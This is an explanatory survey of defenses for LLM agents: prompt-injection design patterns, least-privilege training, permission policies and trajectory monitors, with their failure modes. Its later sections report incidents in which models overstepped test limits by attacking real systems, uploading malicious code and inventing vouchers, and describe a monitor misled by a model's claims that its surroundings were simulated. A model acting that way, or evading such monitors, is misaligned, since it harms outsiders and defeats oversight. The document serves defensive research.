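Checking each call doesn't stop untrusted text from influencing what the agent decides to do. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, consider it unlikely that general-purpose agents can give reliable safety guarantees while both the agents and their defenses depend on current kinds of language model. Better models and detectors may stop more attacks, but they can't guarantee to stop them all. The alternative is to build agents that can't perform arbitrary tasks. Once such an agent has read untrusted text, the text must have no way to trigger a harmful action. They describe six ways to approach this:

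- *Action selector:* The model picks from a fixed menu of actions and never sees the results.
- *Plan, then execute:* The model commits to a list of actions before it reads any outside data.
- *Map-reduce:* Separate copies of the model each read one document and return a tightly limited answer, such as yes or no.
- *Dual model:* One model plans and uses tools without seeing untrusted text, and another reads the text but has no tools.
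- *Code, then execute:* The model writes a short program that calls the tools and passes untrusted text to models without tools.
- *Context minimization:* The system turns the user's message into a specific request and then deletes the message, so that it can't influence the reply.

One of their case studies is a furniture shop's chatbot that files returns and cancels orders. They suggest giving it an action selector that accepts only messages similar to those on a list of legitimate requests. The selector would turn away honest customers whose requests nobody had anticipated. They also recommend locking each conversation to one customer's data, which would enforce the refund policy's rule about who owns an order. The case studies are designs without measured success rates, so they support the claim about general-purpose agents only by argument.

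CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, adds a program and data labels to the previous two-model design. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*, one model turns the user's trusted request into a short program. A second model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text and extracts values such as an email address. The software that runs the program tags each value with its source and the people who may see it, then checks these tags against a policy before every tool call.

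Even when the plan is safe, untrusted text may supply a wrong value to one of its steps. Ji and colleagues showed this with an agent that controlled a front door. CaMeL planned the right steps, but took the ID of the person to admit from a message that an attacker had altered. A policy could forbid IDs from such messages, but the owner had asked the agent to find the ID there.

CaMeLoT extends CaMeL by checking the whole plan before any of it runs. One of its rules is, in plain words:

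always: if the agent sends money, neither the recipient nor the amount came from untrusted text

A program called a *model checker* searches every path through the plan for one that breaks the rule. If it finds one, the planning model can use that path to repair the plan. The model checker can also test rules about the whole plan, such as a rule that every open case must end in a decision or go to a person. Because it simplifies loops, it may reject some safe plans.

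These designs need a trusted request to plan from, but the refund agent's requests come from customers. The shop can solve this by writing the plan itself, since nearly every refund follows the same steps, unlike the general assistant's work.

Separation still leaves many tasks unfinished. Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, divided an agent into a trusted part and a restricted part that handles untrusted data. On AgentDojo, no attack succeeded, and the share of tasks that the agent completed safely doubled from 27.84% to 55.67%, but the agent still failed at more than two tasks in five.

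### Training a model to use less authority

Developers can also teach a model to ask for less access. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tests an instruction to prefer tools with few privileges and to retry at the same level before using a more powerful tool. It also proposes training the model to behave this way.

Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,500 tasks that involved typing commands or calling tools. They scored each run from 0 to 1 on six kinds of authority, such as changing files, running code, reaching outside systems and reading secrets. For each kind, the penalty depended on

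excess = max(authority used − authority the task needs, 0)

If a task needs an authority level of 0.3 for changing files and the model reaches 0.8, the excess is 0.5. Using less authority than the task needs earns no bonus, so the model can't offset an excess of one kind of authority by using less of another.

On 500 new tasks, the share of runs that the model completed correctly and without excess authority rose from 64.36% to 98.48%. Most of the gain came from finishing more tasks, because few runs had succeeded by using excess authority to begin with. That share fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. Tu and Tu reported results from the best of three training runs. On a smaller set of tasks, the other two reached about 86%, compared with 98% for the best.

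The trained model didn't automatically show the same restraint on unfamiliar tasks. On an outside test in which agents choose between a less and a more powerful tool, it used too much privilege in 45.0% of cases, nearly the same as the original model's 45.2%. Telling both models to prefer lower privileges reduced the rate to 37.9% for the trained model and 41.2% for the original. After training on another 400 tasks, half of them modeled on that test, the trained model's rate was 38.1% without the instruction and 26.7% with it.

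Tu and Tu conclude that this training is a useful extra layer but doesn't replace permission gates or isolated environments. A more restrained model would make fewer forbidden calls, but the shop would still need the checker to refuse the ones it did make.

### Who writes the policy, and what if it is wrong?

The shop's staff can write the refund policy once, test it on old cases and correct it. The user of a general assistant often has to set the rules, and may have little time or expertise. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approved about 93% of permission requests, according to Tu and Tu. Many of those requests may have been reasonable, but the high rate suggests that some users approve them without much thought.

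Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether people supervise an agent better when they set rules in advance. The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action separately, another relied on automated review, and a third group wrote rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never".

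The rule writers blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who approved each action, and 14.5 points less than the automated review. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent acted. When asked, they approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through. The three groups' systems differed in several ways, so the rules may not explain the whole gap. Still, the result suggests that writing a policy doesn't help much if the writer leaves the hard decisions for later.

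Expert-written policies can be wrong too. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend heavily on whether the handwritten rules are correct and complete. If a policy is too strict, legitimate tasks fail and someone complains. Both of SEAgent's false positives arose because the experimenters had labeled Wikipedia as an unfiltered source, so the rules blocked agents that had consulted it before trying to record health data or book an appointment. The operator could fix this by changing one label.

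A policy that is too loose is harder to notice, because a missing rule, such as a flight limit, triggers no alert. A policy can also become too loose without being edited. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a tool that starts forwarding data to an outside service while its name and inputs stay the same. The shop should therefore review the policy whenever a tool changes, and its tests should include calls that the checker is supposed to block.

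### A refused call is also an alarm

When the checker refuses a call, it prevents the action, and its record of the broken rule is evidence that something may be wrong. In one of SEAgent's tests, the rules blocked between 11% and 79% of attacks, depending on the type. Each rate was within five points of the rate at which the same type of attack succeeded against an unprotected agent. The rules therefore seem to have blocked calls mainly when the agent was about to do harm, and not when it ignored the attack.

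Some refusals are false alarms. SEAgent had two false positives in 214 ordinary tasks, or about 1%. At that rate, the shop would get about 100 false alarms a day. Noyan suggests that a company could set a permission system to only record violations and pass them to a monitor. But in that mode, a system that withholds a necessary permission in 21% of tasks would flag about one honest task in five.

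The refund policy should do better because its rules don't depend on a model's guess. Honest customers will still trigger some refusals by mistyping an order number or asking to return something that hasn't arrived. The shop could count these refusals and investigate only unusual patterns, such as a chat in which the agent tries to return three strangers' orders. It could treat a call to an unlisted tool as urgent, since no refund requires one.

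The shop gets that last alarm only if the agent can attempt the call. Removing the address-change tool completely prevents its misuse, but then the shop can't find out that the agent would have tried to use it. Tu and Tu showed their model a full list of tools and had a separate program, hidden from the model, judge each call and record even the blocked ones. The shop could do the same with a few tools that the agent never needs, as long as the agent has no other way to reach the database.

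## How well do monitors catch misbehavior in agents with a fixed job?

The shop's checker blocks calls that break a written rule, so it can miss misconduct that nobody wrote a rule for. A monitor might catch some of this misconduct by learning what the agent's normal work looks like from start to finish, much as Forrest and colleagues profiled sendmail by its system calls. In 2025 and 2026, several teams built monitors like this for language-model agents. The monitors differ in how they describe a *run*, the series of steps an agent takes to finish one task.

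### Profiling a triage agent

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) profiled two agents with fixed jobs. One directs patients at a clinic. It matches a patient's description to a list of symptoms, queries a triage tool for recommended departments, and fetches a checklist from each. The other handles purchase requests for a car manufacturer. It finds the responsible division, checks the size of the budget, and submits the request with the right tool. The monitor, also called TraceAegis, uses only the order of the tool calls and each call's inputs and outputs, so an operator can run it without access to the agent's prompts or reasoning.

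A list of past sequences would make a poor profile, because the agent can do the same job in different orders. A patient with ankle pain and anxiety needs two checklists, and either can come first:

keywords → triage → orthopedics → psychiatry

keywords → triage → psychiatry → orthopedics

TraceAegis therefore gives every tool a level, which starts as the tool's earliest position in any normal run. Orthopedics comes third in one of these runs and psychiatry comes third in the other, so both get level 3, and their order stops mattering. TraceAegis then splits each run into units with one tool from each level:

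keywords → triage → orthopedics

keywords → triage → psychiatry

The clinic has 18 departments. For patients who need two of them, there are 306 possible sequences but only 18 units, so a log of normal runs is much more likely to contain every unit than every sequence.

Next, a language model writes a rule for each unit. If the agent sent a patient with knee pain to orthopedics, the rule is "knee pain → orthopedics". The model then merges rules that involve the same tools, which might give "knee pain or arm pain → orthopedics".

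TraceAegis flags a new run if any of its units has never appeared before. Otherwise, a language model compares the run with the rules. A run that sends a patient with back pain to psychiatry would pass the sequence check but fail the content check.

### TraceAegis against ordinary judges

For each agent, Liu, Ruan and colleagues created 150 abnormal runs with an unfamiliar sequence, such as a search for sensitive files, and 150 with a familiar sequence but the wrong content. They compared TraceAegis with language models that judged the runs without a profile. Like many papers on agent monitoring, theirs reports an F1 score:

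F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

*Precision* is the share of alarms that are correct, and *recall* is another name for the detection rate. On a test with 100 bad runs and 100 normal ones, a monitor that flags 60 bad runs and 20 normal ones has a precision of 75%, a recall of 60% and an F1 of 0.67. Flagging all 200 runs would also give an F1 of 0.67, so a score near that level on a balanced test doesn't by itself show that a monitor can tell bad runs from normal ones.

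Each cell below gives the result for the model alone, then for TraceAegis using the same model. The paper doesn't state false-positive rates, but they can be calculated from its other figures, which imply that each test contained 300 normal and 300 abnormal runs.

| Agent | Model | F1 | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.85 → 0.96 | 78% → 96% | 5% → 3% |
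| Clinic | GPT-OSS-120B | 0.86 → 0.95 | 78% → 97% | 2% → 8% |
| Clinic | Gemma-3-27B | 0.67 → 0.81 | 76% → 93% | 52% → 36% |
| Procurement | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.84 → 0.93 | 76% → 93% | 4% → 7% |
| Procurement | GPT-OSS-120B | 0.65 → 0.94 | 49% → 93% | 2% → 6% |
| Procurement | Gemma-3-27B | 0.51 → 0.74 | 35% → 71% | 1% → 22% |

TraceAegis improved F1 for all five models tested, on both agents. However, the false-positive rate rose in five of the ten comparisons, so some of the extra detections may have come from raising alarms more readily.

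The profile helped most when the sequence looked normal. On the procurement agent, GPT-OSS alone caught 13 of the 150 abnormal runs with a familiar sequence, while TraceAegis, using the same model, caught 130. In a typical case, the agent took a request for a service to the division that buys equipment, which a judge with no knowledge of the company might not flag.

Sorting the log into units mattered more than the written rules. On the clinic agent, removing the rules lowered F1 with GPT-OSS from 0.95 to 0.89, while removing the levels that sort the log lowered it to 0.50. Without levels, the model combined visits to three departments into one confusing rule. The mixed factory traffic caused a similar problem. In both cases, the fix did not change how narrow the monitored system was.

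Liu, Ruan and colleagues also tried TraceAegis on a technology company's agent for finding software vulnerabilities, which follows a fixed five-stage workflow. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 runs that the company's testers had manipulated, for example by making the agent write its report before it had checked its findings. The researchers did not report how many normal runs TraceAegis flagged.

This method would suit the refund agent because nearly all its runs follow the same few steps. But TraceAegis's rules mainly list the values that usually go with an action, such as the symptoms that lead to orthopedics. They may not capture the shop's rule that an order must belong to the verified customer, because that rule requires two values to match.

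### Comparing a run with its task

In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) drew on a wider range of work, including banking and telecom requests, and tried three ways of describing a run. The simplest turned each step into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then averaged the lists. Standard anomaly detectors had F1 scores of 0.53 to 0.69 on these averages, while flagging every run in the test would have scored 0.63. Averaging loses the order of the steps and dilutes the bad ones, since one wrong step in ten makes up only 10% of the average.

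Comparing the run with the user's stated task raised F1 to about 0.82. Advani trained a model to produce similar vectors for a task and its own run, and different vectors for a task and a run from another task. In one example, an agent looks up new music releases, closes the music app, fetches a chart of rock songs and opens a podcast app. All four steps are normal for a music assistant, so a monitor can only tell from the user's request that closing the music app and opening the podcast app were unwanted.

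The task description therefore narrows the scope of each run, even if the agent accepts many kinds of request. This should help monitors most with broad agents, because a single-purpose agent gets much the same task every time.

The second version still ignored the order of the steps, and it had trouble when some runs consisted of plain sentences and others of structured tool calls. The final model, Trajectory Guard, reads the steps in order and compresses them into 128 numbers. Training minimizes a combination of two errors:

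total error = matching error + 0.5 × reconstruction error

The matching error is large when a task's numbers are not clearly closer to the numbers for its own run than to those for other tasks' runs. The reconstruction error is large when the model can't rebuild the original steps from the 128 numbers, which suggests that the sequence is unusual. F1 on a validation set was 0.82 with only the matching error, 0.75 with only the reconstruction error, and 0.92 with both.

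On new runs, Trajectory Guard had an F1 of 0.88 for plain sentences and 0.94 for tool calls. Its overall score of 0.92 was within the range of general models used as judges, which scored from 0.81 for Phi-3-mini to 0.95 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The judges were old models, and current ones would probably do better. Trajectory Guard's main advantage was speed. It took 32 milliseconds per run, while the judges took more than half a second, so an operator could use it to check a plan before the agent carried it out. Its F1 fell from 0.96 on runs of two to five steps to 0.87 on runs of more than ten.

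A monitor that checks the refund agent's runs against its task can miss fraud, because the customer supplies the task. If a fraudster asks for a refund on a stranger's order and the agent pays it, the run matches the request. To catch this, the shop would have to compare runs with its own description of the job, which would be the same for every customer and would include less about what each one needs.

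### Finding the step that went wrong

An alarm is more useful if it identifies the faulty step. The agent can then go back to the point just before the error instead of starting again, and a person has less to read. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor to do this. They started with successful runs in reasoning, mathematics, programming, web navigation and simulated physical tasks such as cleaning. In a copy of each run, they planted an error at a chosen step and had a language model continue from there as if the error were real.

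The planted errors were of three kinds. Some made the task fail, for instance through faulty reasoning or a wrong value in a tool call. Others wasted effort, such as cleaning the same object twice. In the third kind, the agent kept going after the task was finished or had become impossible. People who reviewed 500 of the runs agreed with the labeled kind of error in 96.2% of cases and with the labeled position in 94.5%.

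TrajAD is a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on these pairs. On new runs it had an F1 of 0.82, compared with 0.70 for the same model without the training. It located the faulty step in 53.75% of cases, while none of the four untrained models reached 10%.

The scoring may make the untrained models look somewhat worse than they are. To get credit, a model had to name the right step and describe the error in words that overlapped with the reference answer. Liu, Zhang and colleagues added the overlap requirement because models could score about 71.5% on step numbers alone, often by guessing, which suggests the positions of the planted errors were fairly predictable. But the overlap test compares characters instead of meaning, so it may have penalized untrained models for phrasing their answers differently from the reference.

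Even with training, TrajAD failed to locate the error nearly half the time. An agent that went back to the wrong step could repeat the same mistake or undo good work. Some actions, such as sending money, can't be undone, so the shop would have to run the monitor before the agent uses the return tool.

### Checking whether agents keep to their roles

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built HarnessAudit, which compares agents' runs with written permissions instead of learning what normal work looks like, as the monitors above do. It tests both the model and its *harness*, the software that gives the model tools, enforces limits and carries messages between agents. The 210 test tasks cover eight fields, including finance, healthcare and e-commerce. On average, four or five agents work together on each task, and each agent has a role with its own permissions.

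The requests are all harmless, but the tasks include tempting records that the agents have no permission to use. HarnessAudit keeps a log, which the agents can't see, of tool calls, messages, and access to records and files. After the run, a program compares the log with the rules for each role. A score of 1 means no violations, and serious violations lower the score more than minor ones.

| Model and harness | Tools | Records and files | Information sharing | Task completion |
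|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenClaw | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| ChatGPT-5.4, OpenClaw | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| ChatGPT-5.4, Codex | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, OpenClaw | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.82 |

Agents that finished more of their tasks tended to break more rules. They also kept to their permitted tools better than to their permitted records. A typical violation was using a sensible tool on the wrong record, as the refund agent would if it returned a stranger's order.

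In every setup, more than half of the agents broke a rule in the average task. Logs from agents like these would therefore be a poor record of normal work for a monitor like TraceAegis unless someone first checked them against the written permissions.

Liu, Guo and colleagues measured how agents behave but did not test how well a separate monitor detects violations. Their program could find the violations because people had written the permissions in advance. For each task, the rules covered about 55 pairings of a role with a tool. On average, 8.5 of these were useful, 27.9 were forbidden, and the rest were unnecessary but not forbidden.

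### Planted errors and real ones

Three of these studies relied mainly on misbehavior that the researchers had planted. For TraceAegis, they gave the agents improper instructions or false tool results. In the clinic test, for example, a faulty triage tool recommended psychiatry for back pain, and the agent followed the recommendation. TraceAegis correctly raised an alarm, but the agent had done its job, so the test provides little evidence about agents that misbehave on their own.

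For Trajectory Guard, GPT-5 inserted one to three bad steps into good runs. Advani acknowledges that this risks circularity, because bad steps written by one language model may be easy for another to recognize. TrajAD is more vulnerable to this problem because it was trained on the same kind of planted errors it was tested on. Trajectory Guard was trained only on good runs, though it used planted errors to set its threshold.

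Planted errors can also leave clues that real misbehavior might not. Normal runs of the clinic agent averaged 4.7 tool calls, while abnormal runs averaged 3.4 if the sequence was unfamiliar and 6.6 if only the content was wrong. A monitor could therefore classify some runs correctly by counting calls.

Advani also tested Trajectory Guard on two outside collections, where it flagged 86% of 3,802 runs with attacks on agents and 92% of 184 failures in teams of agents. Neither collection contains normal runs, so a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100% on both. The violations in HarnessAudit are more realistic, because most happened while agents worked on ordinary requests.

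None of the four studies tested an agent that was trying to avoid detection. An agent that knew how TraceAegis worked could keep to the usual tools in the usual order and give a plausible reason for each call.

Misbehavior was also far more common in the tests than an operator would normally expect. Abnormal runs made up half of the TraceAegis and TrajAD tests and 46% of the main Trajectory Guard test. F1 falls as bad runs become rarer, because a larger share of the alarms are false. With DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis had an F1 of 0.96 on the clinic agent. If only 1% of runs were abnormal, the same detection and false-positive rates would give an F1 of about 0.37. If one of the shop's 10,000 daily sessions were bad, the same rates would give an F1 below 0.01 and over 300 false alarms a day. At Trajectory Guard's false-positive rate of about 5%, the shop would get about 500 false alarms a day.

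These monitors might still help the shop as a filter. A slower model or a program could check the few hundred runs they flag, and a person could read the few that remain.

### Did any study change only the scope?

All four studies tested agents or monitors, but none widened or narrowed an agent's job while keeping the misbehavior and the monitor the same.

TraceAegis tested a procurement agent and a clinic agent but planted different errors in each, so its results can't separate the effect of the job's breadth from the difficulty of the errors. The procurement agent has dozens of submission tools and makes about nine calls per run, nearly twice as many as the clinic agent. With DeepSeek-V3, F1 was slightly lower for procurement, at 0.93 against 0.96. TraceAegis caught every unfamiliar sequence in procurement and missed a few in the clinic, but it did better in the clinic on familiar sequences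 with the wrong content.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues also trained a version of TrajAD on four of their five fields and tested it on the fifth, simulated physical tasks. Its F1 was 0.83, compared with 0.84 for the version trained on all five, but it located the faulty step in 38% of cases, compared with 53%. Training on the field therefore made little difference to detecting an error but more to locating it. This is mild evidence against the need for a specialized monitor. The experiment doesn't test the effect of specializing the agents, because it varied only the monitor's training.

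HarnessAudit compared single agents with teams of agents in narrower roles and found more violations in the teams. Single agents scored 0.91 on tools and 0.85 on records, while teams scored 0.64 and 0.63. This may be partly because a team has more boundaries to cross. Reading a customer's file is a violation if the file belongs to another agent's role, but may be allowed for an agent that does the whole job alone. Agents in a team also have to pass information to one another, and much of what they leaked was sensitive material sent to a permitted recipient.

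Researchers could run a controlled test like the one proposed for the shop, starting with the clinic agent. They could add booking appointments to its job, then answering billing questions, then drafting the staff's emails, and check at each stage how many of the same misdirected patients TraceAegis caught.

### Monitoring general models

Companies that develop general models have to search much larger and more varied logs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

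Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that the search missed. Anthropic found that set later while gathering records for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

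Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is roughly one in 120 million. A monitor with TraceAegis's 3% false-positive rate would have flagged about 16 million transcripts. Anthropic made the search manageable by looking for one specific sign, which gave the monitor a narrow task despite the broad logs. The search found all four known incidents, but four is too few to estimate a detection rate, and nobody knows how many others it missed.

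Anthropic also monitors how its own staff use its models. Its *Risk Report* (2026) covers both monitoring after the fact and measures that block actions, such as isolated environments and reviews of code changes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this evidence for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of the report led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version.

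Some newer monitors read a model's internal activations instead of its words. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic wants them because models do more of their reasoning without writing it down as they improve, so a monitor that reads only the text may miss more. Anthropic already uses such monitors in production, but its interpretability team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Unwritten reasoning would be just as hard to read in a refund agent that ran on the same model. TraceAegis would not have this problem, since it checks only tool calls.

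We can't conclude that fixed jobs are easier to monitor by comparing TraceAegis's 96% detection rate with these doubts about Anthropic's monitoring, because the two kinds of evidence differ in almost everything besides scope. The TraceAegis figure comes from a test in which half the runs were bad and the researchers knew which ones. METR judged whether a company's safeguards would hold against rare and possibly hidden misbehavior that could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's monitors also watch stronger models. A monitor that catches 96% of misdirected patients could be useful to a clinic yet far too weak to guard against catastrophic misbehavior.

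## What harm can an AI system do without leaving its scope?

Learned profiles, written permissions and network limits all work by detecting departures from what a system normally does or may do. They can't detect harm that the system causes entirely through requests and actions its scope permits. Such *in-scope harm* is probably the strongest objection to the idea that narrow scope makes misbehavior easy to spot.

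### Refunds that the shop should have refused

Suppose the shop refunds an opened product only if it arrived faulty, and asks the customer for a photo of the fault. A customer whose $45 lamp works sends a photo of it switched off and says it is dead. The agent doesn't approve the refund at first, but does after the customer pleads. The customer owns the order, the lamp has arrived, the amount is small, and the money goes back to the original card. The checker allows the return, as it should, because the refund for a lamp that really was dead would look the same.

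The shop could require a photo with every claim, but the agent could still accept bad photos. The shop needs a language model only because part of the decision requires judgment.

Other checks could reveal the wrongful refunds without relying on unusual actions. If customers have to return faulty goods, the most direct check is for warehouse staff to plug in some of the lamps and count how many work. The agent can't influence the result, but the result comes weeks after the refund, and staff can't test cheap items that customers may keep.

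The shop can also watch totals over time. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 claims of faulty goods a day and should refuse 100 of them. If it starts approving everything, approvals jump from 900 to 1,000, while chance alone would typically move the figure by 9 or 10. The shop could notice on the first day. If the agent wrongly approves only 10 claims a day, the excess is lost in the daily variation at first. But the excess grows in proportion to the number of days *n*, and the random variation only with its square root:

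excess ÷ typical variation = 10*n* ÷ (9.5 × √*n*)

By the ninth day the ratio is above 3, which would rarely happen by chance. This assumes that the share of valid claims stays the same, and one bad batch of lamps would change it. The shop also needs a correct starting figure. If the agent has been too generous since its first day, its record has no stricter period to compare with.

A person who reviews a sample of the decisions doesn't need a baseline. If 10 of 910 approvals are wrongful, a reviewer who reads 50 a day has about a 43% chance of seeing at least one. The odds improve if the reviewer focuses on chats in which the agent first refused and then approved. The reviewer has to see the photo itself, because the agent's summary may repeat the agent's mistake.

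Finally, the shop can make the agent record a reason for each refund, such as "the photo shows a cracked base", and have a second model look for the crack in the photo without reading the chat. The shop can then test a specific claim rather than a vague judgment. The second model has to check the photo because a fluent explanation can mislead a monitor that only reads it.

As in the acne pilot, these checks take less work when the scope is narrow because every case involves the same question. The same checks could work for the general assistant's refunds if the shop can identify them, but its contract summaries would need different outcomes, totals and reviewers.

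Some in-scope harm can't be detected by checking the agent's output. Anthropic mentions a business test in which its model Claude Fable 5 rationalized fixing prices, a practice it had earlier described as unethical. Setting prices would be a pricing agent's whole job, and a price agreed with a competitor can look ordinary. Most companies measure profit, and by that measure the agent would look good. To detect the price fixing, the company would have to look at the agent's messages to the competitor or its stated reasons.

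### Jobs in which good and bad behavior look alike

The breadth of a job is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to monitor. It also matters how closely the forbidden acts resemble the permitted ones, and whether a monitor can see the difference:

| Job | Permitted act | Forbidden act | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling customers where their parcels are | Reading an order | Changing an address | The tool |
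| Refunding faulty goods | Refunding a broken lamp | Refunding a working lamp | The state of the lamp |
| Testing hacking ability | Breaking into a practice machine | Breaking into a company's machine | The owner of the machine |

Tests of hacking ability are narrow in that the model typically gets one practice target and one piece of hidden data to retrieve. But the task consists of actions that a monitor would flag in almost any other deployment.

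In July 2026, such a test went wrong at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some aimed at real people. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

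The agents could reach outside systems without breaking out, because AISI had given them internet access to download tools. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the task as solvable only by going beyond the intended limits. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, found it entirely unsurprising that agents attacked real targets under these conditions.

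AISI had no monitor designed to watch the test as it ran. The behavior began on July 25, and the institute's general security monitoring raised the alarm on July 28, when data left a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. Anomaly detection worked only because the agent's use of Tor was unusual even for a hacking test. If it had used an ordinary connection, the attack might have lasted longer.

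The four incidents Anthropic found in its own transcripts also happened during hacking exercises. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target, and deleted a user's account. An internal research model mistook the real internet for a replica and broke into outsiders' accounts, but stopped once it identified the systems as real. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its practice target unreachable and tried to abandon the exercise, but a configuration error kept the run going, and the model then broke into an outsider's machine. According to Anthropic, the model in all four cases was still trying to solve its assigned exercise.

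Anthropic later tested whether its existing monitors would have caught three of the incidents. One monitor judges each action before the model carries it out, and another reads the record afterward:

| Model | Actions the first monitor would have blocked | What the second monitor flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | About 1% of actions |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | About 50% of actions during the attack |
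| Internal research model | 7% | The incident, probably only because the model had remarked on the harm |

The 7% may be so low because the run looked much like a normal exercise, and the monitor had instructions not to block normal exercises. The second monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this and classified the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions. A monitor of the refund agent could make the same mistake if it accepted the agent's description of a photo.

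The filters that Anthropic uses to stop customers from hacking would have ended all three runs almost immediately, based on the instructions alone. They would presumably end a well-behaved test just as quickly. Anthropic doesn't use them in hacking tests because they flag too much. Newer monitors that block attempts to leave the test environment caught the behavior reliably, but Anthropic built them to catch escapes of this kind, so their success is little evidence that they would catch other kinds of misconduct.

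### Was the harm really in scope?

Checking who owns a machine in a hacking test is much easier than checking whether a lamp works before a shop refunds it. If the testers list the permitted machines and block the rest, an attack on a real company clearly falls outside the scope. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

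None of the four prompts said which systems were in scope. Anthropic replayed part of the Opus 4.7 incident to see how much this omission mattered. In the unmodified replays, the model went on to interact with the real company's systems about 69% of the time. Evidence that the company was real barely changed that rate. A notice on one of the company's systems saying that access was not permitted reduced the rate to about 23%, and most of the remaining actions only read data. A forceful message from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

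So the harm was in scope largely because nobody had clearly drawn the boundary. But one model's response to a written warning is a weak guarantee. *Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance from November 2026, advises against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, and recommends limited permissions and credentials that operators can quickly revoke.

The boundary is harder to draw when the job requires the internet. An agent that is allowed to download a tool from a public website can often use the same site to post messages or open accounts. All of this would count as normal under a list of permitted sites, so the rules would have to cover what the agent does on each site. In August 2026, a practitioner with a business in this field reported a test on a small dataset they had built, in which declaring an agent's tools removed the false alarms but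 left all the harmful runs undetected.

### When the scope grows

Even a well-defined scope changes. The shop starts selling furniture, and $900 refunds become normal. It opens accounts for hotels, which return 20 lamps at once. Then it gives the agent a seventh tool, for sending replacements, which raises the number of possible three-call sequences from 216 to 343. Each change is reasonable, but together they mean the monitor must accept a much wider range of behavior. The behavior of household devices drifted in a similar way when their manufacturers updated the software.

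The obvious solution is a profile that keeps learning, but such a profile can also learn to accept misconduct if the misconduct grows slowly. Suppose the agent refunds $400,000 a day, and a monitor raises an alarm when a day's total is more than 5% above the average of the previous 30 days. Wrongful refunds then begin to grow by $800 a day. The middle of the 30-day period is 15.5 days ago, so once the growth has lasted a month, each day's total exceeds the average by

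15.5 × $800 = $12,400

This is about 3% of the total, so the monitor raises no alarm. After a year, the shop is losing $292,000 a day. With a fixed baseline of $400,000, the monitor would have raised an alarm on day 26.

These figures are invented and leave out random variation, which would sometimes cause false alarms. Ordinary growth in sales would also set off the fixed-baseline alarm. The shop could measure refunds as a share of sales and run both monitors, one to catch sudden jumps and the other to catch slow change. A person would have to approve any change to the fixed baseline.

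A scope can also widen in practice while its written limits stay the same, because a more capable model can do more with the same permissions. AISI had judged the risk of giving agents internet access acceptable for earlier models, and it acknowledges that it did not revisit this judgment quickly enough as models became more capable. If the shop replaces the model behind its refund agent, it should treat this as a change of scope, even if the tools and policy are identical.

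One remedy is to give each scope a version number that covers the model, the system prompt, the tools, the limits, and the kinds of customers and products. Every log entry includes the number, so the monitor doesn't treat behavior under one version as evidence about another. Before a new version goes live, the shop reruns its old tests and adds new ones for whatever has changed. People read a larger sample of decisions for the first few weeks.

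AISI did something like this after its incident. It paused its highest-risk hacking tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed the design of its tests before resuming most of them around October 1. OpenAI announced in August that it would review how it agrees on scope, internet access, monitoring and stop conditions with outside testers. Both acted after something had gone wrong, whereas a version number is meant to prompt the review beforehand.

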